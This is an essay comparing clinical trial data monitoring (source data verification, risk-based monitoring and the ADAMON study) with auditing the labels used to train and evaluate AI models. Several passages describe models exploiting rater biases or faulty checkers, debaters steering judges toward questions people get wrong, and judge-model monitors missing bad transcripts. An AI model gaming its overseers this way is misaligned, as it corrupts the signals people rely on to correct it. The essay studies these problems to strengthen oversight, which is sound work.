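# Risk-based auditing of oversight labels: what clinical trial monitoring implies for AI training and evaluation

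## Oversight labels, clinical records and the cost of checking them

An oversight label is a judgement by a person, a program or another AI model on something an AI system has produced. Training labels shape what the system learns to do. Developers use evaluation labels to score a system and tell whether it is better or safer than the one before. Some labels of both kinds are wrong, because annotators get tired, answer keys contain misprints, and grading programs accept answers they should reject.

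Checking every label a second time would find many of these mistakes, but it would be expensive. Organisations that run drug trials faced the same problem earlier. They used to compare every figure a hospital reported with the patient's own notes. They learned that this rarely changed a trial's main conclusion, and have since moved towards checking the records where a mistake is likely or would matter most. AI developers similarly have to decide when checking selected labels works as well as checking all of them. The answer from clinical trials applies only by analogy, and only as far as labels resemble clinical records.

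### How developers make and use labels

The most familiar training label is a preference between two answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), two different language models answered the same prompt, and three to five people independently judged which answer was better and explained why. Developers use such preferences to train a reward model, a separate AI model that predicts, as a number, how much people would like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher numbers, without annotators checking those answers. If the annotators were biased toward long answers, the reward model will probably have learned that bias, and the language model will learn to write at length.

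The judge can also be a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. Its developers trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from an earlier DeepSeek model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they put each pair to that model four times, shuffled the order of the answers, averaged the verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear margin. They also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. These precautions guard against a judge that favours an answer for its position or length.

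Where a program can check the answer, developers can do without a reward model and use a pass or fail verdict directly as reward. A maths problem comes with a reference answer, the model puts its own answer in a box, and a rule compares the two. For programming problems, prepared tests do the same job. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, in this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm gave every attempt a score relative to its group:

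A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and training makes attempts with a positive score more likely in future. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and that only the pass mark counts. Each right attempt then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker passes one wrong attempt by mistake, that attempt's score rises from −0.58 to +1.48 and the score of each right attempt falls to +1.48, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the wrong attempt from the right ones.

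*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, recommends program checks wherever the task allows. They cost almost nothing and return the same score every time, whereas a reward model is an approximation that the model being trained can exploit. But a faulty test repeats its fault in every label it produces. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 graded attempts in each, which comes to about 5.3 million labels. A person who spent one minute checking each label would need about 89,000 hours, or close to fifty working years.

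There are fewer evaluation labels than training labels, but each one affects the results more. The simplest example is an answer key. DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a number, and average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. If an entry in such a key is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses credit, and any model that gives the same wrong answer gains it.

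Safety evaluations seldom have an answer key. Anthropic has used a tool called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one AI model simulates a scenario and converses with the model under test, and a "judge" model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. According to Anthropic, the scores also direct human reviewers to the most concerning transcripts. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but they may never see a bad transcript that received a good score.

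### From the patient's notes to the trial database

A clinical trial record starts as a source record, such as a hospital chart, a laboratory result, a heart tracing or a patient's diary. Staff at the trial site, usually a hospital or clinic, copy the items that the trial plan requires into a case report form, the standard form for reporting each participant's data, now often electronic. In *Safe and efficacious artemisinin-based combination treatments for African pregnant women with malaria*, for instance, the electronic form had built-in consistency checks, and its entries went to a central server. The trial team locked the final database for analysis only after resolving all queries.

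Many of those queries come from a monitor, who checks the site's work on behalf of the sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) explain in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, that monitors must be independent of the site's own activities. Their classic task is source data verification (SDV), comparing the data in the case report form with the source record. Say a nurse writes down a systolic blood pressure of 138 and a colleague types 183 into the form. The monitor sees the mismatch and raises a query, and the site corrects the entry. In *Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)*, a trial of cooling after cardiac arrest, monitors query missing data as well as wrong data. Because SDV requires source records, investigators in *Randomized adaptive assessment of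 post COVID syndrome treatments (RAPID)* must keep source documents to which a monitor can trace every entry in the form.

Monitors have traditionally travelled to each site, and verification takes up a large part of the visit, according to *Remote Source Document Verification in Two National Clinical Trials Networks*. Lane, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of source data verification in a multicentre cancer trial (PROTECT)*, measured the effort in a British trial of prostate cancer treatments. Two experienced data managers spent an average of 51 minutes per participant checking 161 sets of records, about 137 hours in all. They could obtain only 90% of the records they requested, and reading medical notes took knowledge that not every checker has. Duke University's *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations* (2019) cites one calculation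 that puts SDV at about a quarter of the budget for phase 3 trials, the large late-stage tests of a treatment.

### Matching the parts

| In a clinical trial | In AI training and evaluation |
|---|---|
| Source record, such as the patient's notes | Ground truth about the output, where there is any |
| Entry in the case report form | The label |
| Trial site and its staff | Labeller: an annotator, a grading program or a judge model |
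| Monitor | Auditor who re-examines labels |
| Estimated effect of the treatment | Difference in score between two models, or the behaviour that training produces |

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the international standard for trials of medicines, defines an audit as an independent examination of whether a trial's processes are sound, separate from routine monitoring. Auditing labels, by contrast, is what trials would call monitoring.

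The comparison is weakest in the top row of the table. SDV works because the clinical notes exist independently of the form. Similarly, a label on a maths problem with a known solution can be checked against that solution. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives creative writing as an example of questions "without a definitive ground-truth", for which the reward model scores the answer without a reference answer. An auditor can only compare such a label with a better judgement, made with more expertise, more time or more people.

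Sometimes a better judgement is hard to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) arranges research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone is not an obstacle, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because the auditor may well share the labeller's flaw and miss the error.

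For cases like these, a trial's sponsor can appoint an adjudication committee, a procedure separate from SDV, to decide whether, say, a reported heart attack meets the trial's definition of one. The European Medicines Agency guideline advises that members should typically not know which treatment the patient received. The equivalent for labels would be an auditor who knows neither which model wrote the answer nor what the first labeller decided.

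In SDV, a monitor who finds that the form matches the clinical notes has confirmed that the data were copied correctly, but not that the blood pressure cuff was accurate. Labels involve almost no copying, because the annotator's click is itself the record. Most label errors are therefore errors of judgement, which are more like a faulty cuff than a typing slip. So even solid evidence that SDV seldom matters would not by itself show that judging labels afresh seldom matters.

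Another difference is that training labels, including wrong ones, affect how a model behaves after training, whereas what a hospital writes on a form does not change a drug's effect on a patient's blood pressure. Evaluation labels are closer to trial records in this respect because they are used to measure a model without changing it, at least until the developer starts using the scores to choose between models.

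### Kinds of error

A bathroom scale can illustrate the difference between random, systematic and differential error. If its owner occasionally misreads the dial, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the error is random. It has nothing to do with who is on the scale, and averaging enough readings makes it small. If the scale always reads two kilos heavy, the error is systematic, which means it recurs with some feature of the situation, and averaging more readings won't remove it. If two friends compare weights using their own scales and only one scale reads heavy, the error is differential. This is a systematic error whose rate or size differs between the things compared, so it biases the comparison.

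A label error is random if it is unrelated to the models being compared and to any feature a model could learn. An annotator who hits the wrong button one time in fifty produces random error. An annotator who prefers confident answers, right or wrong, produces systematic error, which becomes differential if one of the two models being compared writes more confidently than the other. Systematic error can also be exploitable, meaning that a model can learn to trigger it to gain reward. The direction of an error matters too. A false acceptance is a bad output labeled good, and a false rejection is a good output labeled bad.

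Clinical researchers also distinguish systematic error from other error. At Duke University's workshop, participants gave badly calibrated equipment as an example of a systematic error that statistical checks can detect even in small trials. TransCelerate, an industry group, suggested that the US drug regulator describe the aim of the newer monitoring as avoiding "systematic error, not all error".

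### Systematic human error as an alignment problem

The distinction also matters in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists systematic human error among its open problems. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the problem roughly as follows. Developers align a model using human raters' preferences about the text, code or actions it produces. The raters know less about the task than the model does, and they have limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. How can the developers still end up with a model whose outputs are good, rather than merely look good to the raters?

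AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing rules that lead imperfect participants to a good result. Its suggestions include giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several raters' answers and letting raters talk before they vote. Pooling works well against random error but much less well against a bias that all the raters share. AISI also assumes that each output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time. Auditing depends on the same assumption, because without it no label could be wrong.

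Requiring that human judgements be wrong only rarely may not be enough, because the error rate depends on which questions people are asked. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by researchers at AISI, discusses this problem for debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The post assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which. Suppose people err on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Debaters trained to win might steer towards the questions people get wrong, and the error rate on the questions actually put to people could then be anywhere up to 100%. An audit of ordinary questions would still accurately report an error rate of 1%.

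A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. The reply was that a team with more expertise and more time can sometimes get more accurate answers, which gives "some purchase" on ε if one also knows which questions to sample. This is a limited answer, in which the team's better judgement stands in for a source document.

Bowkis and colleagues, who also work at AISI, expect training to make the problem worse, because a model that learns from human approval loses the mistakes reviewers notice and keeps the ones they miss. Typing errors in hospital records are not filtered in this way. This is more an argument than a measurement, but if it is right, an auditor needs a way of checking that the original raters lacked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that approval can serve as a training signal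 only if someone audits it against independent measures of how good the oversight was.

Checking every label would not solve the problem either. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among the main bottlenecks in human supervision, along with biased judgement and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's own expertise. AISI has a related concern that people who audit the actions of AI agents struggle to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they see is fine. An auditor checking millions of mostly correct labels would have the same difficulty, and might well miss errors that a fresher colleague checking a few hundred well-chosen labels would find.

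## What full checking of clinical records found

The evidence that source data verification (SDV) rarely changes a trial's conclusion comes from a fairly small number of trials. In each, the trial team analysed the data as the hospitals had reported them, then again after monitors had checked the forms against the patients' notes. Larger studies count the entries that monitors corrected, which is easier but less informative because a correction may not change any result.

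### A cancer trial analysed twice

*The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) reported what seems to be the first comparison of this kind. The trial tested an experimental treatment for advanced cancer in 533 patients at 75 British centres. While it ran, staff relied on modest safeguards, such as drop-down menus, automatic date checks and some statistical cleaning before each interim analysis. After recruitment closed, the trial's managers decided to verify every important item for every patient. A small team of monitors visited the hospitals in 2006 and 2007 and entered their findings in a new database, so there were now two versions of the trial's data.

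The date of diagnosis differed between the versions for 10% of patients. The date of death differed for 13 patients, two of them by exactly one year, presumably because someone had typed the wrong year. The monitors also found 29 deaths that were missing from the original database, 15 in the control group and 14 in the experimental group.

None of this changed the main result. The team summarised survival, the primary outcome, as a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates in the two groups. A ratio above 1 favoured the experimental treatment. The ratio was 1.18 both with and without SDV, and the p-value was 0.068 without SDV and 0.064 with it. Both p-values are just above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a modest shift could have made the result significant, but the 29 extra deaths did not.

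A second outcome, the time until the cancer progressed or the patient died, had many more errors. Checking changed the recorded time for a quarter of patients, in some cases by more than a year. Yet the hazard ratio changed only from 1.29 to 1.30. The errors went in both directions and affected both groups about equally, so they largely cancelled out.

### Why the tumour response result moved

The trial also measured how many patients' tumours shrank, and on this measure checking made the new treatment's advantage much smaller. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of a response in the experimental group by the odds in the control group, fell from 2.45 to 1.67, and the p-value rose from 0.0003 to 0.03.

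| | Control group (266 patients) | Experimental group (267 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour responded, original data | 26 | 56 |
| Tumour responded, after SDV | 33 | 51 |
| No scan available, original data | 126 | 100 |
| No scan available, after SDV | 103 | 95 |

Seven more responders in one group and five fewer in the other were enough to produce this change, because there were so few responders that each one had a large effect on the result.

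Part of the explanation is that classifying a tumour's response takes judgement. Under the trial's criteria, a tumour has partly responded if its measured diameter shrinks by at least 30%, so a slightly different measurement can change the classification. The two databases disagreed on 62 of the 460 scans classified in both. In 39 of those 62 cases, one database recorded a response and the other did not. Dates of death require much less interpretation. Two people who look up the same death will normally write down the same date, and any typing error would be unrelated to the treatment.

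Missing scans are the rest of the explanation. The monitors found 125 scans that the original database lacked, and they missed 35 that it held. The analysis counted patients without a scan as having no response, so a missing scan could hide a real response. Subtracting the published totals shows that SDV supplied a classification for 29 control patients who previously had none, but for only 14 patients on the experimental treatment. The gaps in the original data may therefore have made the new treatment look better than it was. The imbalance could be due to chance, and Tudur Smith and colleagues report that the extra scans themselves were spread similarly across the groups.

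Nobody knows which odds ratio is closer to the truth. The doctors who first read the scans knew each patient's treatment, which might have biased them, but a clinician who did not know the treatment later reviewed the scans. The monitors may have lacked the medical knowledge to classify scans well. Tudur Smith and colleagues concluded that SDV was probably the wrong tool for this outcome. They suggested tracking which scans were due and having an independent committee read them without knowing the treatment.

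Most oversight labels are judgements, so they are more like the scan readings than the dates of death. The unchanged survival result is therefore weaker support for light auditing of labels than it first appears.

### Two later trials

ICON6, an academic trial of the drug cediranib in ovarian cancer, allowed a similar comparison. The trial had used fairly light monitoring. When the drug did well, its maker, AstraZeneca, wanted to use the trial to apply for a licence and expected regulators to require more checking. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) reports that contractors spent 594 visit days at 63 sites and raised 3,253 queries, and that staff then checked the trial database against the forms. These two steps changed the recorded time of progression or death for 34 patients, but the hazard ratio (below 1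 favours cediranib) stayed at 0.57.

AstraZeneca also arranged for independent radiologists to reread the scans without knowing who had received the drug. Their readings gave a hazard ratio of 0.64, which lowered the estimated reduction in the rate of progression or death from 43% to 36%. The drug still clearly worked. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the difference, because the local doctors hadn't known the treatment either, but it may be partly due to leaving out the 4% of patients who had no scan or report to review. Even so, rereading the scans changed the estimate more than all the checking of forms and notes had. It is also the part of ICON6 that most resembles an audit of labels.

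The whole exercise was the trial team's main task for two years and took the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff, in addition to the contractors. Embleton-Thirsk and colleagues thought this much work was hard to justify.

The most expensive comparison comes from I-SPY COVID, which tested 11 drug treatments in 1,111 severely ill patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, when monitors could not visit hospitals. Staff filled in a short checklist for each patient every day, and committees reviewed the pooled data. Nobody did any SDV until the treatment arms had closed, when a US government funder asked for it. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors verified 340,532 data fields from 333 patients, which led to changes in 1,234 fields, or 0.36%. Nine of the changes affected the primary outcome. All nine were to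 dates of recovery, which moved by a median of two days, and the conclusion about every drug stayed the same.

The checking took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million. That is about $4,900 for each of the 1,234 changed fields (Abbasi and colleagues give $4,862), or about $680,000 for each corrected recovery date. The work averaged nearly 11 minutes per field checked, including travel, meetings and answering queries.

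The 0.36% calls for some caution. For much of the exercise the hospitals chose which patients the monitors would check, and they may have picked tidy records. On the other hand, ordinary data cleaning continued during the same months, so the figure includes corrections that had nothing to do with SDV. The unchanged verdicts are not very surprising, because ten of the 11 treatments had already failed to show the large benefit the trial was designed to detect, and moving nine recovery dates by a few days was unlikely to change that. The British cancer trial was a harder test because its p-value was just above the threshold.

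### How often monitors correct an entry

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. Sites or reviewers corrected 3.7% of the data after first entry, counting all methods of review. Source data verification (SDV) led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of all data, and automatic checks and other reviews led to the remaining corrections. That share ranged from 0.5% in studies of how the body processes a drug to 2.7% in cancer studies.

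Sheetz and colleagues counted corrections but did not rerun any trial's analysis without them. They also could not separate critical data from trivial data. They inferred from how few entries changed that SDV has a negligible effect on data quality. If the 1.1% included the main outcome of a small trial, the effect could be large.

The article's ten authors also worked for companies with an interest in the answer. Seven worked for drug companies, which pay for SDV, and three for Medidata, which sells software for running trials and whose database supplied the figures. The article declares no conflicts of interest. Its numbers are plausible, since the academic teams that ran the British cancer trial and ICON6 reached similar conclusions about their own main results, but its stronger claims about what should replace SDV deserve more caution.

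In *Impact of source data verification on data quality in clinical trials*, Andersen, Byrjalsen and colleagues (2015) measured the errors that remained after monitoring in three large trials with 2,566 participants. Monitors had verified some participants' data completely and others' only in part. Once the databases were final, the researchers verified all the data again, more than 3 million fields. The error rate was 0.27% where the first check had been complete and 0.53% where it had been partial.

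Complete SDV thus roughly halved the errors but removed very few in absolute terms. Andersen and colleagues estimated that about 370 data points had to be fully checked for each error avoided. At the $18 per field that I-SPY COVID spent, this would come to about $6,700 per error. That figure is only a rough guide because the trials differ so much, but it is close to what I-SPY COVID paid. A later comparison, *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023), found overall error rates of 0.37% under traditional monitoring and 0.40% under risk-based monitoring.

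The number of errors a check like this finds depends heavily on how many there are. If 5% of a set of labels were wrong and an auditor caught every error, the auditor would find one error for every 20 labels checked. The figure of 370 comes from carefully collected clinical data, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for labels.

### Events that nobody recorded

A monitor who checks a form field by field can correct a wrong entry, but an event that the site never entered leaves no field to check. A computer can spot some omissions without anyone travelling to the hospital, such as a missing blood pressure reading, because every patient should have one at every visit. A missing adverse event (any unwanted medical event during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it) is harder to spot, because most patients will not have had a given event and an empty list can be correct.

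Monitoring visits seem to uncover some of these events. In the typical study that Sheetz and colleagues examined, sites entered 7.5% of all adverse events within a day of when the relevant visit's data were first verified, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, such as those that put a patient in hospital, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Even 7.5% is a lot compared with the 1.1% of data that SDV corrected, a figure that excludes events entered late.

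Timing is weak evidence of cause, as Sheetz and colleagues acknowledge. A site might have entered an event that week because a laboratory result had just arrived, or because a data manager had asked why a patient was taking a new medicine. The site might also have taken longer than a week to enter an event the monitor had found. The true contribution of the visits could therefore be smaller or larger.

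It is also unclear which part of a visit helps. Sheetz and colleagues distinguish SDV from source data review, in which the monitor reads the notes to see whether the site is following the trial plan and documenting it properly. They asked TransCelerate's member companies about serious problems that internal auditors had found at trial sites and in trial processes. The companies attributed 39% of the 1,376 findings to shortcomings in source data review and 11% to shortcomings in SDV. Reading a whole record with an open question in mind is probably more useful for finding omissions than comparing its entries one by one.

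In ICON6, checking the clinical records raised the highest recorded grade of high blood pressure for 12% of patients during each phase of treatment, and never lowered it. Most of the changes came from readings in the notes that the sites had not reported. This appears to be because the grading scale changed early in the trial. Under the new version, a single reading of 140 over 90 could count as a moderate adverse event, but many doctors kept using the old version, which depended more on whether the patient needed a change in treatment.

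This systematic error affected all the treatment groups, so it did little harm to the comparison between them, but the original data understated how often patients had raised blood pressure. Annotators who keep applying an old version of their guidelines would make the same kind of error, and their labels would look consistent with one another.

I-SPY COVID used a daily checklist that may help prevent omissions. Staff had to record whether each of a list of common complications had occurred. Later SDV found only two adverse events that the trial had not captured anywhere, compared with 198 already recorded for the same patients. Without a comparison group, it is hard to be sure the checklist was responsible, but the same approach is easy to apply to labels. An annotator who only has to choose the better of two answers may never mention that both contain a dangerous error. If the form includes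 a required question about dangerous errors, the annotator has to answer it, and an auditor can check that answer.

### What the monitors missed

Monitors make mistakes too, although the comparisons so far have mostly treated the verified data as correct. In the British cancer trial, the original team had identified four patients who should not have been in the trial. Three had their first scan too long before joining, and one had the wrong type of cancer. The monitors checked these patients' records and marked all four as eligible. Tudur Smith and colleagues guessed that the monitors lacked clinical knowledge. The monitors' data also lacked 29 serious adverse events that were in the original database and included 36 that were not.

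Tudur Smith and colleagues also compared the verified data with a national death register. The dates of death differed for 53 of the 533 patients, and the researchers thought the register was more likely to be right. The hazard ratio calculated with the register's dates was again 1.18. They estimated that using the register cost about £2,000, compared with £21,400 for verifying survival at the hospitals.

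Fabrication is even harder to detect. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite a European stroke trial in which one site invented data on 438 patients. Statistical checks on the pooled data exposed the fabrication after on-site monitoring had missed it.

Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, searched the literature to find out how much monitors generally miss. They found 28 relevant articles, but none measured the accuracy of SDV in absolute terms. That would require knowing the true value of each item and counting how many errors the monitors caught and how many they missed. The articles instead compared one imperfect method with another. When two records disagree, either may be wrong, and if both contain the same mistake, the comparison will not reveal it.

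The missing quantity is auditor sensitivity, the share of real errors that an audit detects among the items it examines. Assuming that all the changes in I-SPY COVID were genuine corrections, the true error rate was 0.40% if the monitors caught 90% of the errors and 0.72% if they caught half. Both rates are low, and neither would obviously threaten the trial's conclusions. But sensitivity may be much lower for the errors that matter most, such as enrolling a patient whom only a specialist would recognise as ineligible, and an average would not show this.

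Hamidi and colleagues warn that reducing SDV without knowing how many critical problems would go undetected goes against the principles of good clinical practice. They also suggest that lighter monitoring may seem harmless because SDV is so prone to error that doing less of it makes little difference. If so, the low correction rates in these studies are weaker evidence that the original data were good than they appear to be.

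The same problem would arise with labels. If a developer has 10,000 labels reviewed a second time and almost none change, the labels may be good, or the second reviewers may share the first reviewers' blind spots. Planting some labels known to be wrong would help distinguish the two cases, provided the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

### What "rarely changed conclusions" covers

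Of the 28 articles that Hamidi and colleagues reviewed, only four compared a study's results before and after correcting its errors. These covered the British cancer trial, ICON6, a database of heart operations and a group of HIV clinics. I-SPY COVID came after the review. The claim about randomised trials therefore rests on a handful of direct comparisons, supported by larger studies showing that monitors correct few entries. The claim concerns which treatment did better on the main outcome, in trials that already had other safeguards.

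Without randomisation and those safeguards, checking can matter much more. Giganti, Shepherd and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of data quality and source data verification on epidemiologic inference*, studied nine HIV clinics in Latin America and the Caribbean where researchers also used the routine patient records. Auditors compared 250 patients' records with the source documents and found discrepancies in 17.1% of the values, mostly because information was missing. They told each clinic what was going wrong, and some clinics re-entered whole variables for all their patients. About two years later, the estimated share of patients who died within three years of starting treatment had risen from 6.9% to 8.7%, and the hazard ratio linking a past AIDS diagnosis to a new AIDS-related illness had fallen from 7.55 to 2.04.

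The audits were only partly responsible for these changes. The clinics had added more than 3,000 patients in the meantime, and when Giganti and colleagues looked only at patients present in both versions, mortality was similar before and after the audits. The network had also changed how it recorded earlier AIDS diagnoses, which may explain part of the fall in the hazard ratio. But even among the same patients, the rate of AIDS-related illness was higher after the audits, at 20.9% compared with 18.6% before.

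Missed deaths lower the measured mortality in a group of clinics, but a randomised trial that misses deaths in both groups can still rank the treatments correctly. Similarly, an AI developer might want to know whether a new model gives fewer harmful answers than the old one, or whether its rate of harmful answers is below some limit. The trials offer some reassurance about the comparison if label errors affect both models alike, but very little about whether the absolute rate is below the limit.

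Finally, the trials measured only how checking changed data already collected. In all three, the systematic verification began after recruitment had ended, too late to improve how sites recorded data for most of their patients. Earlier checks can improve how sites record data. Lane and colleagues used their comparison to make the forms in a running trial more consistent across sites. At one HIV clinic, auditors traced a run of wrong laboratory test dates to the way the clinic had trained its data entry staff, so the clinic could correct the old entries and prevent new errors. A before-and-after analysis of a finished trial does not count errors that SDV prevented in this way.

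## How risk-based monitoring works and how it fared in tests

Reanalysing a finished trial can't show what would have happened if monitors had checked less from the start. That requires a prospective test, in which researchers give some sites full monitoring and others a lighter version, then compare the two. Researchers have run only a few such tests, and regulators changed their advice before the results were available.

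In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency both encouraged sponsors to focus monitoring on likely and important risks, according to *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials. The international standard for drug trials adopted the idea in December 2016 with its second revision, ICH E6(R2). Sponsors were to develop a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach" and could rely on central monitoring alone where they could justify it. The third revision, E6(R3), kept the risk-based approach in 2025. The pandemic also pushed sponsors toward risk-based monitoring by keeping monitors out of hospitals, according to *Lack of transparent reporting of trial monitoring approaches in randomised controlled trials*.

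### The steps of a monitoring plan

Both agencies' 2013 papers refer to a German method for rating a trial's risks, first published in 2009. Its developers later tested it in the ADAMON study, reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017). Their plan is a good example because it specifies how much to check.

The first step is to decide which data are critical. These normally include the patient's consent, the criteria for joining the trial, the main outcome and any serious adverse events. A patient's height may be critical in one trial and barely matter in another, so the ADAMON team drew up a separate list of critical data for each trial.

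The team then rated the trial as a whole by asking how risky the treatment was compared with ordinary care, whether anything else endangered the patients or the results, and how robust the trial's procedures were. A trial counts as more robust if its procedures are simple and its main outcome is easy to assess. A trial rated high-risk got almost full monitoring anyway, so ADAMON tested the lighter plan only in trials of low or intermediate risk.

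A trigger is a warning sign at a single site. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) lists the triggers used in three British cancer trials. One is that a site has returned fewer than 80% of the forms due and has more than 20 outstanding. Another is that more than half of a site's missing or queried items have waited over three months. An unusually low rate of serious adverse events can also be a trigger, since the site may be failing to report them.

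A quality tolerance limit usually applies to the whole trial. A sponsor might allow at most 5% of patients to lack a result for the main outcome. If the trial crosses that limit, the cause may lie in its design, which visiting one hospital won't fix. *Centralized Monitoring as Best Practice*, from ACRO, an association of companies that run trials, lists both site-level risk indicators and tolerance limits among the parts of a plan.

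Once the trial is running, staff at the coordinating centre look for problems in the pooled data. For *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011) wrote programs that search for visits dated on weekends or holidays, values too close to the average, odd correlations and a preference for certain digits. For instance, if nearly all of a site's blood pressure readings end in zero, somebody is probably rounding or guessing.

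Monitors still visit sites, but they check only part of the data. In ADAMON's intermediate-risk trials, the monitor first visited a site after it had recruited one or two patients. The amount of later checking depended on whether the monitor judged that the site had noticeable problems.

| | Intermediate-risk trial, site with problems | Intermediate-risk trial, site without problems | Low-risk trial |
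|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | Usually at least three a year | Usually at least one a year | One in total |
| Patient exists and gave consent | Every patient | Every patient | Every patient recruited so far |
| Other key data | At least 50% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients recruited so far |
| All remaining data | One patient | One patient | Nobody |

At a site with 40 patients and no noticeable problems, the monitor would check all 40 consent forms, the key data of at least eight patients and the complete record of one. Consent needs checking for every patient because each has a right to it, and a sound form for one patient is no evidence that the next patient's form is sound.

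Monitors check the one complete record to catch systematic errors. If a site enters every weight in pounds instead of kilograms, any patient's record will show it. An error that affects one patient in ten has only a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a single record, so this check is useful mainly for errors that affect almost every patient at a site.

The last step is escalation. If central monitoring found irregularities, the site got an extra visit. Monitors also re-rated each intermediate-risk site every year, which could move it from 20% checking to 50% or back. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, similarly distinguish the risk assessment before a trial from the continuing assessment that directs visits during it. Escalation is easy to neglect. Monitoring reports from some ADAMON trials suggested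 that sponsors had reacted too weakly to monitors' findings, and systematic problems persisted.

### Whether lighter monitoring leaves more errors behind

*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a systematic review published by Cochrane, found only eight prospective studies that compared ways of monitoring trials, and described the evidence as "limited in terms of quantity and quality". Only two of the eight compared a risk-based plan with full on-site monitoring, and ADAMON was the larger of the two.

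Brosteanu and colleagues randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to risk-based or full monitoring. Full monitoring meant complete source data verification (SDV) for every patient. At or near the end of each trial, auditors who didn't know how a site had been monitored examined patients' files for major violations, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or failing to report a serious adverse event. They counted only violations that monitoring had not corrected.

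The auditors found at least one major violation for 64.2% of patients at fully monitored sites and 59.2% at sites under the lighter plan. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the odds of a violation under the lighter plan were 0.96 times those under full monitoring, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.39. Full monitoring could at best have lowered the share of patients with a violation by about eight percentage points, and it took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

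This was a non-inferiority test, a test of whether the cheaper option is worse by more than a limit set in advance. The team had expected violations for 5% to 10% of patients and chose a limit that would have allowed a rise from 7% to 12%. Because the limit was set on the odds scale, it would also have allowed a rise from 50% to 65%, which few people would call harmless. This doesn't undermine the conclusion, since the result was well within the limit, but it shows how much a finding of "non-inferior" depends on the limit chosen.

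In total, 996 of the 1,618 audited patients had at least one major violation, with rates ranging from 18% in the best trial to 99% in the worst. Lighter monitoring may therefore have done as well as full monitoring partly because neither did much to prevent violations. Brosteanu and colleagues saw no consistent fall in violations among patients who joined a site later, though a fall would be expected if visits had taught the staff to avoid them.

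Many of the violations came from the trial plans themselves. In 227 cases a site had ignored a rule about when to change a patient's treatment, and Brosteanu and colleagues thought some of the rules were needlessly complicated or ambiguous. Other violations were fairly technical, such as 180 problems with the date beside a patient's signature. More checking against a bad rule mostly produces a longer list of violations, and the same would presumably happen to a developer who audited labels against an unclear guideline without rewriting it.

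Monitoring did correct some consent problems. Of the 432 patients for whom monitors had reported a problem, 298 no longer had one when the auditors arrived. The auditors also found problems for 76 of the 970 patients whose consent the monitors had passed. If all the monitors' findings were genuine and the auditors missed nothing, the monitors had caught 432 of 508 problems, or 85%. Estimates of the share of problems that checkers catch are rare, but this one comes from signatures and dates, which are easier to check than a medical judgement.

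ADAMON also supports using samples to measure how common errors are. Monitors reported problems for 62% of the patients they checked under full monitoring and 64% under the lighter plan. But checking a sample doesn't correct the records outside it. Among serious adverse events that sites had reported late or not at all, 50 of 162 were still missing under the lighter plan, compared with 23 of 128 under full monitoring. These are raw counts from a secondary analysis, so they aren't conclusive.

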